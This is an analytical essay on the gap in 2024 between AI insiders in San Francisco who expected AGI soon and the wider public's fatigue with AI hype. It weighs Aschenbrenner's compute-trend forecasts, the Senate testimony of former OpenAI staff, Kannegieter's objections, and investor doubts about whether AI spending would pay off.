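# San Francisco's belief in imminent AGI and the public's fatigue with AI hype in 2024

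## What "feel the AGI" meant, and how AI looked from outside in 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. Several companies in and around San Francisco are trying to build it. The best known is OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2024, many people who worked at these companies, or moved in the same circles, expected AGI within years. Elsewhere, enthusiasm was fading. Investors wondered when they would get their money back, critics called talk of AGI a sales pitch, and many people had lost interest after seeing a chatbot make a mistake.

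"Feel the AGI", a slogan from inside OpenAI, came to stand for the conviction that AGI is close. The opposite mood can fairly be called "hype fatigue", meaning doubt, irritation or boredom after repeated large claims about AI. People have explained the divide in roughly three ways. Insiders may have seen what was coming before everyone else, their surroundings may have misled them, or the public may have been worried all along but had other things to attend to. Each explanation could be partly right.

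### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

People have long disagreed about what AGI means. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no pithy definition. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main financial backer, tied the term to profits. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* cites all three as evidence that people define AGI to suit their business arrangements.

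The matter was still unsettled in 2026. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman put himself "70 to 80% there", while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived. Huang meant only an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building another Nvidia. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks today's language models are imitators whose users credit them with abilities they lack. Huang and Marcus might agree on nearly everything a given system can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists, so the claim that AGI is near is less informative than it seems without a definition.

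Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was then its chief scientist, distinguished it in 2023 from AGI, which only matches people. Some writers use a stricter definition. In an August report on departures from OpenAI, Fortune (2024) described systems more capable than all of humanity combined. The word has since become common at the company. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase.

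A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some similar level of AI, will arrive. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever thought superintelligence could come within ten years. Timelines are hard to compare because one person's may refer to AGI and another's to superintelligence, which could arrive years apart. Most timelines also cover a range of dates with different probabilities, even when people mention only one date. Altman said in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. He could honestly have said this whether he thought the chance was one in ten or nine in ten.

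### Where the slogan came from

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within a week. During the crisis, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in *The Atlantic*, which made public a habit previously confined to the company: Sutskever leading his colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" The programmer Simon Willison, who recommended the article at the time, thought the crisis grew out of a deep disagreement between people who wanted to get products to market and people who wanted to move cautiously towards AGI. The public therefore learned of the slogan in the context of a dispute about safety. Later retellings differ about the setting. Fortune (2025) describes chants around a campfire, and Tech Policy Press describes them around the office.

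Hao interviewed some 90 current and former OpenAI employees for her later book, *Empire of AI*. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, retell a scene from it in which Sutskever told his team in 2023 that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", adding that nobody would have to go in. He reasoned that governments would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger. One researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group at OpenAI who thought AGI would bring "literally a rapture". Two other people present confirmed the bunker remark, according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*.

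These are mostly anonymous recollections by people who had lived through a bitter split, and people tend to forget the tone of a remark first. Still, three witnesses to the bunker remark is decent support. The rapture quotation is often misread. The researcher who said it was describing *other people* at OpenAI, and even there only one faction held such strong beliefs.

Other staff often used the phrase in "tongue-in-cheek ways", as Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute put it, though he heard a serious side to it too. Jan Leike used it seriously when he resigned in May 2024. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to build superintelligence safely. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and told his former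 colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravitas their work called for, as Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May. He was using the slogan as a reproach, in effect saying that people who really believed AGI was coming would be more careful.

The same belief reached OpenAI's commercial side, where the head of sales called her team the "AGI Sherpas". The chant, the rebuke and the sales title all came from one company within a couple of years, and all reflected the assumption that AGI was on its way.

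A related question caught on alongside the slogan. On 23 November 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who often mocked people afraid of AI, posted "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and since fallen out with it, replied that something must have scared Sutskever. Fortune (2023) noted that the board had given only vague reasons for firing Altman. Nobody had shown that Sutskever saw anything in particular. The question's premise, that people inside the laboratories have evidence that people outside lack, matters a good deal for judging the insiders.

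From there the two phrases spread through San Francisco as marks of belonging. *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, quotes both as examples of the believers' mantras. Its writer spent her first two years in the city avoiding such talk, which struck her as immature and mystical. Then, one by one, people she knew "started converting". One friend came to town to decide whether to leave a finance job for an AI laboratory. In a forum thread titled *What is the best / most proper definition of "Feeling the AGI" there is?*, a user who identifies strongly with the phrase has trouble defining it. One definition offered there is that you feel the AGI if you picture billions and then trillions of autonomous AIs, rather than a somewhat better chatbot and some call-centre layoffs. By that definition the phrase is more about scale than dates, so someone who thinks AGI is fairly far off could still feel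 it.

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August, Fortune reported, he was saying the term was not useful. The slogan was still in use in February 2026, when *The Atlantic* ran the headline *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (Wong, 2026).

### The view from outside

Sharon Goldman's *Fortune* article *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (2024), published on 6 August, described how the mood around generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had changed over the previous few weeks. The complaints she listed were mundane: chatbots stumbled over basic questions and made things up, and large companies could not use the tools because of worries about accuracy, liability and security. Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, draws a "hype cycle" in which excitement about an invention peaks, collapses into a "trough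 of disillusionment" and recovers as people learn what the invention is good for. Gartner judged that generative AI had passed the peak and was heading down.

Goldman did not think the technology was going away. She wrote that ChatGPT and its rivals had already become part of people's lives, and she expected the trough to bring small useful improvements and fewer proclamations about AGI. Most of the disappointment she reported was with products that had earned or saved companies less than they had hoped. People could think an office chatbot was a waste of money in 2024 without having any opinion about AI in 2030.

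Other critics objected to the idea of AGI itself. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that picks apart claims about AI. In a recording on 2 December 2024, Bender said she was waiting "exhaustedly" for the bubble to pop, and that people seemed to be appealing to some sentient machine intelligence more often as the bubble persisted. She called AGI a myth that OpenAI had based its business on from the start. Her fatigue was much more principled than the office manager's, but a headline about "AI hype" would have covered both.

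### 2024 in dates

- 14 May: OpenAI (2024) announces that Sutskever is leaving. Leike resigns the same day.
- 17 May: Leike publishes his farewell, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has dissolved the superalignment team.
- 4 June: Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI.
- June: Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, publishes "Situational Awareness", an essay arguing that AGI is near and that few people have noticed.
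- June to August: The bank Goldman Sachs and the venture capital firm Sequoia question whether spending on AI will pay off.
- 5 August: The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has its worst selloff in two years.
- 26 August: Fortune reports further departures of OpenAI safety researchers, and that of co-founder John Schulman.
- September: OpenAI releases o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering.
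- November: Reporters describe slowing gains at the leading laboratories, and talk of a plateau follows, meaning the claim that AI capabilities had stopped improving much.
- Late 2024: Altman says AGI might arrive in 2025.
- December: OpenAI announces o3, the successor to o1.

Good and bad news for the believers alternated all year, so someone who stopped reading in August or November would have had a different impression from someone who read through December.

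In the spring and summer entries, the insiders who made news were mostly leaving their jobs. Some OpenAI contracts had clauses under which staff who criticised the company could lose their equity, as the Marketing AI Institute noted when Leike left. Current employees therefore had a reason to keep quiet, and the public heard about danger disproportionately from people who had quit or been pushed out. Fortune (2024) pointed out on 15 May that Sutskever and Leike were following Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over a leak. The pattern of departures fits both a sceptic's view that such warnings came from grievance and a sympathetic reader's view that only these people were free to talk.

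### Insiders, policy elite, public

Insiders are current and former staff of the leading AI laboratories and the people who work closely with them. The signatories of the June letter covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) are a clear example. "San Francisco" is shorthand, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Living in the Bay Area does not make someone an insider, as the early scepticism at jasmi.news shows.

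The policy elite are legislators and officials, their staff, and the think-tank researchers and commentators they listen to. As a group, they had not adopted the insiders' view in 2024. In remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in 2026 in *AI #162*, the policy writer Dean Ball said he sensed that opinion among prominent Americans on Twitter was only then shifting. He added that one more moment that people could spin as AI "hitting a wall" would bring the old view back. This is one close observer's impression of a very online part of the elite.

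The wider public is everyone else, the people pollsters reach in a random sample of adults. Investors, technology reporters and academic critics such as Bender and Marcus don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They know far more about AI than the public does, but they are not insiders, and most have no hand in policy. They voiced much of the skepticism in 2024, so it is easy to mistake their views for the public's.

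### Belief, concern and salience

When people say that San Francisco and the rest of the country disagreed about AI, they may mean a gap in belief, concern or salience. Belief is whether, and when, someone expects AGI. Concern is whether someone thinks AI will do harm. Salience is how high AI ranks among the things a person cares or votes about. Pollsters need a different question for each. They can measure belief by asking "When, if ever, will AI match people at most intellectual tasks?" and concern by asking "How worried are you about AI?" To measure salience, they need a question that does not mention AI, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", because naming a topic prompts people to have feelings about it.

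Dana, an invented respondent who manages a dental practice in Ohio, answers a pollster's call in October 2024. She is very worried about AI. Someone has used a cloned voice to try to swindle her mother, and she suspects an algorithm of turning down her patients' insurance claims. But she thinks the idea that machines will match people at most intellectual work in the next ten years is science fiction. She names prices as the country's most important problem, followed by health care. She doesn't mention AI, and no candidate's position on it would change her vote. Dana scores high on concern and low on both belief and salience. A reporter could write that the public shares the laboratories' fears if they saw only her answer about worry, or that nobody cares if they saw only her answer about the country's problems.

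The opposite set of attitudes is just as coherent. An engineer can expect AGI by 2027, think about it every day and look forward to it without much worry.

Leike's position is risk urgency, the view that severe harm from advanced AI is a near-term problem that needs action now. It combines a belief that powerful AI is close, concern about what it will do, and enough priority to act. Polls usually report these views separately, which makes it hard to tell how many people hold all three. In an invented example, 60% of adults are worried about AI and 30% expect AGI within ten years. The share who are both worried and expecting AGI could be anywhere from zero, if everyone who expects it is among the unworried 40%, to 30%. If only 2% would name AI as the country's top problem, then at most 2% hold all three views.

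## The insiders' case that AGI was near and few had noticed

Leopold Aschenbrenner held all three views, and in June 2024 he published the best-known statement of them. He had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team until the company fired him that April. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document and OpenAI treated this as leaking sensitive information. He had graduated from Columbia University in 2021, at nineteen. His 165-page essay came out alongside a new AGI investment fund he had founded.

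### The few hundred

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen. When he announced the essay on his blog, he wrote that "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." Analysts who covered Nvidia thought 2024 might be close to the peak, and commentators still repeated that a chatbot only predicts the next word. Aschenbrenner expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and superintelligence to arrive by the end of the decade.

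He doesn't explain where "a few hundred" comes from, and it seems to be a guess about his own circle. In the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he says he knows, or is one acquaintance away from, everyone who could plausibly run a government AGI project. Someone with those contacts would keep meeting the same few hundred people whether or not others elsewhere had reached the same conclusion.

Aschenbrenner says in a note under the introduction that everything in the essay came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or San Francisco gossip. If that is true, the evidence was openly available, but most people had not put it together. This makes his case much easier to check than the question of what Ilya saw.

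Aschenbrenner was also less typical of the industry than he sounded. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, recommended the essay as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations, but included a warning from its managing editor, Scott Rosenberg. He thought that many people at OpenAI and elsewhere believed AGI would grow out of today's language models, but that most experts did not. At OpenAI, at least, the believers included Altman, the chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that the company knew how to build AGI and was turning its aim towards superintelligence. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, from the Future of Life Institute, quotes that post alongside an OpenAI researcher who called controlling superintelligence a "short term research agenda".

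### Counting the OOMs

Aschenbrenner defines AGI fairly strictly, as a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He complains that other people are loosening the term so much that a really good chatbot would qualify. He allows that robotics might take longer. He chose AI research because a machine that can do it could also speed up work on the tasks machines still can't do.

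In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, he estimates when AGI will arrive by "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude, of *effective compute*. An OOM is a factor of ten, and compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also includes gains from better training methods. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the calculation, he counts that as one OOM, the same as buying ten times as many chips. He then follows two trends.

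The first is raw computing power. For about fifteen years, the compute behind the leading AI systems had grown by roughly 0.5 OOM a year, or a little more than tripling annually. This was several times faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb for improvements in chips, because companies were also spending far more money.

The second is better algorithms, which he also estimates contribute about 0.5 OOM a year. The longest record comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. For language models he relied on the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or 0.45 OOM. The two ends of the interval give about 0.7 and 0.26 OOM a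 year. Over four years, that adds up to between one and three OOMs, which is also the range Aschenbrenner gives. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from 2026, cites two other estimates that imply halving times of 6 and 7½ months, so Epoch's central figure looks reasonable.

The two trends each add half an OOM a year, so together they add one OOM, a tenfold gain, every year. Over four years, that is a 10,000-fold gain. Aschenbrenner compares the coming step with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could barely count to five, while GPT-4 did better in 2023 than most high-school students on their exams. The table compares the two steps in OOMs.

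| Step | Raw compute | Algorithms | Total | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3.5–4 | 1–2 | 4.5–6 | about 30,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Both trends for four years | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10,000 |
| Aschenbrenner's range to the end of 2027 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 3–6 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Aschenbrenner's best guess | | | about 5 | 100,000 |

Four years on trend gives a 10,000-fold increase, but his headline forecast is about 100,000-fold. The missing factor of ten could come from raw compute growing by 3 OOMs instead of 2, but he thinks this would take a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion and calls it only "plausible", whereas he thinks 2 OOMs very likely. It could also come from counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, which is nearly five years. Either explanation is defensible. But the claim people remember, that the next step would be as big as the last one,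 requires the upper half of his range. On the trends alone, the next step is less than a third of the lowest estimate for the previous one.

Adding the trends together also carries some risk. Epoch AI points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that some algorithmic advances depend on compute. Its example is a memory-saving technique from 2019 that did little for the small models of the time but became important once models were large. If so, the trends partly overlap, and a laboratory that could no longer afford bigger computers would probably make fewer algorithmic advances as well.

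The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is inferring how capable a model would be if effective compute did rise 100,000-fold. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, so one more step of that size should reach a PhD student or an expert. He admits that such comparisons are "difficult and flawed", but he has to rely on them because the trend lines don't show when a model could do AI research.

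He has better evidence for a weaker claim, that people who bet against the trend kept losing. When researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. Professional forecasters predicted modest improvement by June 2022. The actual figure was 50%, above the top of their range, and by 2024 it was over 90%. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam before 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later. This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI won't be able to do something, but a weaker reason to trust a particular date for AGI, because exam results don't show how far a model is from being able to do a job.

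### From chatbots to agents

Aschenbrenner's third source of progress is "unhobbling", which matters at least as much to his argument as the other two. He argues that developers release models hobbled, with abilities the models have no good way to use, and that removing an obstacle can bring a large gain for little extra compute. For example, language models used to answer hard mathematics problems more or less like a person who had to give the first answer that came to mind, until people learned to prompt them to reason step by step.

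His most convincing figures come from METR, an organisation that tests how well models carry out tasks on their own. The same underlying GPT-4 model completed 5% of METR's tasks in its raw form, 20% after the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% by mid-2024, with better training, tools and software around it. An Epoch AI survey of such techniques found that many gave gains equivalent to using 5 to 30 times more compute. He concedes that unhobbling is the hardest of the three to quantify, and he leaves it out of the 100,000.

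He thought three obstacles remained. Models knew nothing about the company they were working for, they could not use a computer the way an employee does, and they could not think for long. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months. He guessed, based on an experiment with the board game Hex in which extra thinking time partly substituted for extra training, that 10,000 times more thinking might improve a model as much as 1,000 times more training. He called a model without these obstacles a drop-in remote worker, able to join a company, read its documents and work alone for weeks to finish a project.

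In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that such workers would then be put to work on AI research. Automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, adding another 5 OOMs or more. He considers possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of compute for experiments, and concludes that none would definitely slow things down. Most of the essay's dramatic claims depend on this stage, for which he had no trend line.

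He is more open about what could go wrong than his reputation suggests. He says that developers were running out of internet text to train on, that repeating the same text soon stops helping, and that there was "a very real chance things stall out". He also says that companies cannot keep multiplying their spending once a single cluster costs a noticeable share of the economy, and that the easy gains in chips will run out too. He thinks that if AGI does not arrive in the 2020s, it might be a long way off. A reader who accepts his account of the trends could therefore put substantial odds on AGI by 2030, and also on a long disappointment if it has not arrived by then.

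### Toner and Saunders in the Senate

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until the crisis of November 2023. On 17 September 2024, she was one of four witnesses at a Senate judiciary subcommittee hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said she saw the biggest gap between insiders and the public on the subject of AGI. Outsiders tended to treat it as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the companies trying to build it treated it as a serious goal. Many of them thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as 1 to 3.

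Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 falls at the far end of the shorter estimate. On Toner's account, only some insiders thought AGI was imminent, and the more common view put it at any time up to the mid-2040s. She was reporting her impression from years of conversations, without a poll of the laboratories, and she didn't say how many people held each view. Her impression suggests that the industry was neither sure AGI was two or three years away nor inventing the prospect for investors.

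She did not endorse the short estimates herself, writing that she did not know how long there was to prepare for smarter-than-human AI. She said experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect and that there is no neutral way to settle the question. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough on safety, she replied that it depended on how fast its research went, and that the company's most aggressive predictions "may well be wrong", according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024). Her case for acting early required only a real possibility of human-level AI in the next decade or two. This claim is much easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's, and it does not depend on any of the dates in his essay being right.

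William Saunders's view was closer to Aschenbrenner's. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, most recently on the superalignment team, and had resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, though significant gaps remained. His main evidence was OpenAI's announcement, days earlier, that its new reasoning model, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. Saunders had trained for years for that competition as a teenager, and o1 had done better than he had, in an area close to his own job.

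At the end of the hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said he put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, but that it would probably take longer. He said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. The word "plausible" in his prepared statement was evidently compatible with odds of about one in ten. Those odds are a good reason to worry, but they also mean he thought AGI would probably not arrive by 2027.

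When Blumenthal opened the hearing, he told the room that one to three years was the latest prediction before the committee, leaving out Toner's "some".

The other two witnesses were also insiders, in that they had worked on AI at large companies. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and doubted that building one was a sensible goal. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, had trained as a sociologist and had found it hard to decide what he thought about AI wiping out humanity. He told Blumenthal that the date of AGI's arrival might not matter much. The insiders did not share a timeline for AGI.

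### Kannegieter's objections

Trent Kannegieter, who worked at the robotics company Blue River Technology, published the most detailed reply to Aschenbrenner that summer. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) appeared on the legal and security site Lawfare on 2 August, about six weeks before the hearing. Kannegieter did not rule out AGI, but he argued that the 2027 date depended on four leaps of faith, and that solving the problem behind each would take new tools and more time.

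Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a high schooler. A competent teenager can learn to drive and can be trusted not to invent court cases or suggest thickening pizza sauce with glue. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which most teenagers can't. If models and people are good at such different things, putting them on one scale tells us little about how capable the next model will be. I can't find a good answer to this in Aschenbrenner's essay. He blames the uneven performance on hobbling, which may explain why GPT-4 was bad at some things but doesn't justify the scale. He could drop the school ages and say only that more effective compute will make models much better, but then he would have no reason to name 2027 as the year for AGI.

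Kannegieter's next objection is that language models match patterns and do not reason. He cites studies in which a model that had learned "A is B" could not infer that B is A, and in which GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic never exceeded 10% once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed so that memorised text would not help, the best AI score in July 2024 was 43%, against a human average of 84%. He concludes that models have not learned the underlying rules and will not learn them through scale alone.

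The best evidence against the view that the reasoning problem would take years to solve is o1. In June, Aschenbrenner had guessed that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) might teach a model to plan, notice its mistakes and try again. Three months later, Saunders told the Senate about o1's gold medal in a programming contest. That evidence is limited, though, because contest problems are short and have answers that a computer can check. AI research often has neither feature, and Kannegieter worried mostly about unfamiliar situations in which nobody knows the right answer yet.

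The two men partly agree about data. Aschenbrenner himself raised the shortage, but answered that the laboratories were working on it and that deep learning had overcome every earlier obstacle. Kannegieter calls this faith that researchers will find a solution, which seems fair. He adds that lawsuits might take away data that companies already use, that AI-written text might pollute the rest, and that a lot of expertise has never been written down. Aschenbrenner's model for overcoming the shortage is AlphaGo, the program that got better than any human at Go by playing against itself, but Kannegieter points out that most tasks, unlike Go, have no clear winner.

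Two points support Aschenbrenner. Kannegieter cites analysts whose median date for running out of good public text was 2028, just after Aschenbrenner's forecast ends, so by their estimate the shortage had about an even chance of arriving too late to matter. Also, success is easy to check in some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests or a valid proof. These tasks are close to the skills an AI engineer needs, so the Go method might work in the area that matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument, even if it fails at writing novels or running a hotel.

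The last leap concerns hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce. Aschenbrenner uses the word once in 165 pages. Kannegieter points out that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was right 90% of the time, and that a research bot would build each new result on its earlier fabrications.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. If the model also catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake is about 90%. So an AI doing research can still make things up sometimes, as long as it gets good at checking its work. Aschenbrenner expected that it would. Kannegieter thought that checking requires an internal picture of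 the world, which models lacked. I think this was their most important disagreement, and in August 2024 neither had strong evidence about it.

Kannegieter also cites a survey of AI researchers, who did not see even odds of automating work like AI research until 2060, or all labour until the 2100s. An insider would answer that expert surveys have a poor record, and could point to the researchers who underestimated progress on MATH. But those researchers were forecasting results on one exam, and it's not obvious whether they would be too cautious or too optimistic about the automation of whole jobs.

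Finally, Kannegieter found it strange that Aschenbrenner kept admitting serious problems and then carrying on as before. Aschenbrenner includes caveats ("the error bars are large"), but they are less prominent than claims such as "Before the decade is out, we will have built superintelligence." Kannegieter worried about what governments might do if they believed such claims and missed the caveats.

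Kannegieter's dates, though, were closer to the laboratories' than his tone implies. He discusses an alternative in which AGI is delayed by about ten years. That would put it in the late 2030s, well within the 10 to 20 years that Toner said many insiders expected. If Toner was right, a typical laboratory employee might have agreed with Kannegieter on timing more than with "Situational Awareness".

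### What insiders could know that others could not

The strongest argument for trusting insiders is that people in the laboratories had evidence most outsiders lacked. They had watched the trends for years, seen models before release, and used the best systems every day. This argument doesn't depend on the essay being right in detail.

The trends are the most solid of these. Toner said that ChatGPT may have looked like a one-off leap from outside, while the researchers who built it saw it as one step in work they had been doing for years. Someone who correctly anticipated the last three models has earned some credibility about the next one. But most of the data was public, so the insiders' advantage came more from paying attention than from having access. Algorithms were the exception, because by 2024 the leading companies had stopped publishing their efficiency gains, which their staff could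 see but Epoch AI had to estimate from outside.

The argument from unreleased models is harder to weigh. The current and former employees who signed the June letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony, wrote that AI companies held "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems". That information could just as well be about disappointing results, as the word "limitations" suggests. Kannegieter also quotes OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as saying that the models in its laboratories were not that far ahead of what the public could use for free. She had commercial reasons to say so, but people usually suspect AI executives of exaggerating how advanced their models are.

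Toner, Saunders and Aschenbrenner had also left OpenAI before they spoke up, like most of the insiders in the news that spring and summer. To show the Senate how fast AI was advancing, Saunders cited a result that OpenAI had announced publicly.

Evidence from daily use is personal and hard to pass on. Aschenbrenner writes that AGI used to be an abstraction to him, a matter of models and probability estimates, but had come to feel "extremely visceral". Someone who works with a system all day learns things that a benchmark misses, including how quickly last year's failures disappear, but may also learn to work around its failures without noticing. In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner mentions having gone all-in on Nvidia, with leverage, in early 2023. That bet is decent evidence that he meant what he said, since he made it more than a year before the essay, but it also gave him a financial stake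 in other people coming to agree.

Kannegieter allowed that the companies might have secret breakthroughs that answered all his objections, but wrote that if so, they should publish them so that others could check. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, called in one chapter for the laboratories to lock down their research before China stole it. Under his plan, outsiders would have been least able to see the best evidence that AGI was near. The signatories of the June letter wanted employees to be able to take concerns anonymously to regulators and to an independent body with the expertise to judge them. They wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

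## The skeptics' case that the Bay Area was misled by its own enthusiasm

Skeptics made three independent arguments. Outsiders could not test the laboratories' unreleased models, but they could read Nvidia's accounts. In June 2024, analysts at two financial firms compared spending on AI chips with revenue from AI products and found that spending was far higher. Academic researchers doubted that building bigger models would lead to AGI. Critics of the industry suspected that people in San Francisco were confident more because those around them were than because of evidence.

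### Where the revenue would come from

In September 2023, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, warned in *AI's $200B Question* that companies were buying too many GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He thought the surplus would still do good in the long term. When he repeated the calculation in June 2024, the answer had tripled, so the new article was titled *AI's $600B Question*.

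Cahn doubles Nvidia's annual sales to estimate the cost of the data centres, because chips make up about half of that cost and energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest. He then doubles the result to estimate how much revenue the businesses that rent the computing power need, because he assumes they have a gross margin of 50%, with computing taking up half their revenue. He published the totals and the gaps, and the other rows are derived from them by division and subtraction.

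| Billions of dollars | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's annual sales | 50 | 150 |
| Cost of the data centres | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue needed to justify them | 200 | 600 |
| AI revenue Cahn was willing to assume | 75 | 100 |
| Gap | 125 | 500 |

He rightly called his assumptions generous. He credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion each in new AI revenue a year, and six other companies, including Tesla and Tencent, with $5 billion each. OpenAI, which had by far the largest AI revenue of any startup, was then taking in $3.4 billion a year.

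Chips last several years, so the revenue from one year's purchases can arrive over several years. Comparing a single year's income with the $600 billion is therefore a little harsh, but only if the buying stops. Companies that spend at the same rate every year eventually need $600 billion in revenue every year.

Some readers had answered the 2023 essay by comparing GPUs to railways, which people built before there was much to carry on them. Cahn partly agreed, but argued that a railway between two cities has something close to a monopoly, whereas anyone can open a data centre and rent out GPUs by the hour. Chips also go out of date faster than track. Nvidia's next chip, the B100, was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, or twice as much computing per dollar. Investors who had bought the previous model would soon be competing with people who had paid half as much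 for the same computing power.

*Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024), an August episode of the podcast 20VC, discussed whether someone can believe both that AI will change the world and that companies are spending too much on it. Cahn had already written that both were true. He expected AI to create a huge amount of economic value, and thought cheap computing would help startups while investors took most of the losses. His essay treated AGI as a bad reason to buy chips, describing a "delusion" spreading from Silicon Valley that everyone would get rich quickly "because AGI is coming tomorrow". Even Aschenbrenner had not predicted AGI that soon, and Cahn gave no argument about when it would come.

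Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI*, published on 25 June 2024, is mostly a set of interviews with people who disagree with one another. The bank put planned spending on data centres, chips and the power grid at about $1 trillion over the coming years. Jim Covello, its head of global equity research, asked "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He thought the comparison with the early internet got the economics backwards, because Amazon had no shops to run and could sell books for less than Barnes & Noble from the start, whereas AI was replacing low-paid work with very expensive technology. His team had found that AI could update the historical figures in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

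Covello thought investors were too sure that the cost of AI would fall. He believed chips had become cheaper for decades because rivals such as AMD kept pressing Intel, and that Nvidia had no such rival. His colleague Kash Rangan, who covered software companies, expected costs to fall as they always had. Both men cited a Sun Microsystems server that cost $64,000 in the late 1990s. Rangan said that within three years companies could get the same capabilities for a fiftieth of the price, or about $1,300. Covello argued that the internet had needed far fewer servers than AI needed chips, so the total cost started much higher.

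Rangan has the stronger argument. Cahn's own figures showed computing per dollar doubling with one new Nvidia chip, even with no serious competitor to Nvidia in sight. Better algorithms also cut costs. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a task that costs six times as much with AI as with a person would cost the same in about 21 months. This is only a rough guide, because Epoch measured the cost of training models, not running them.

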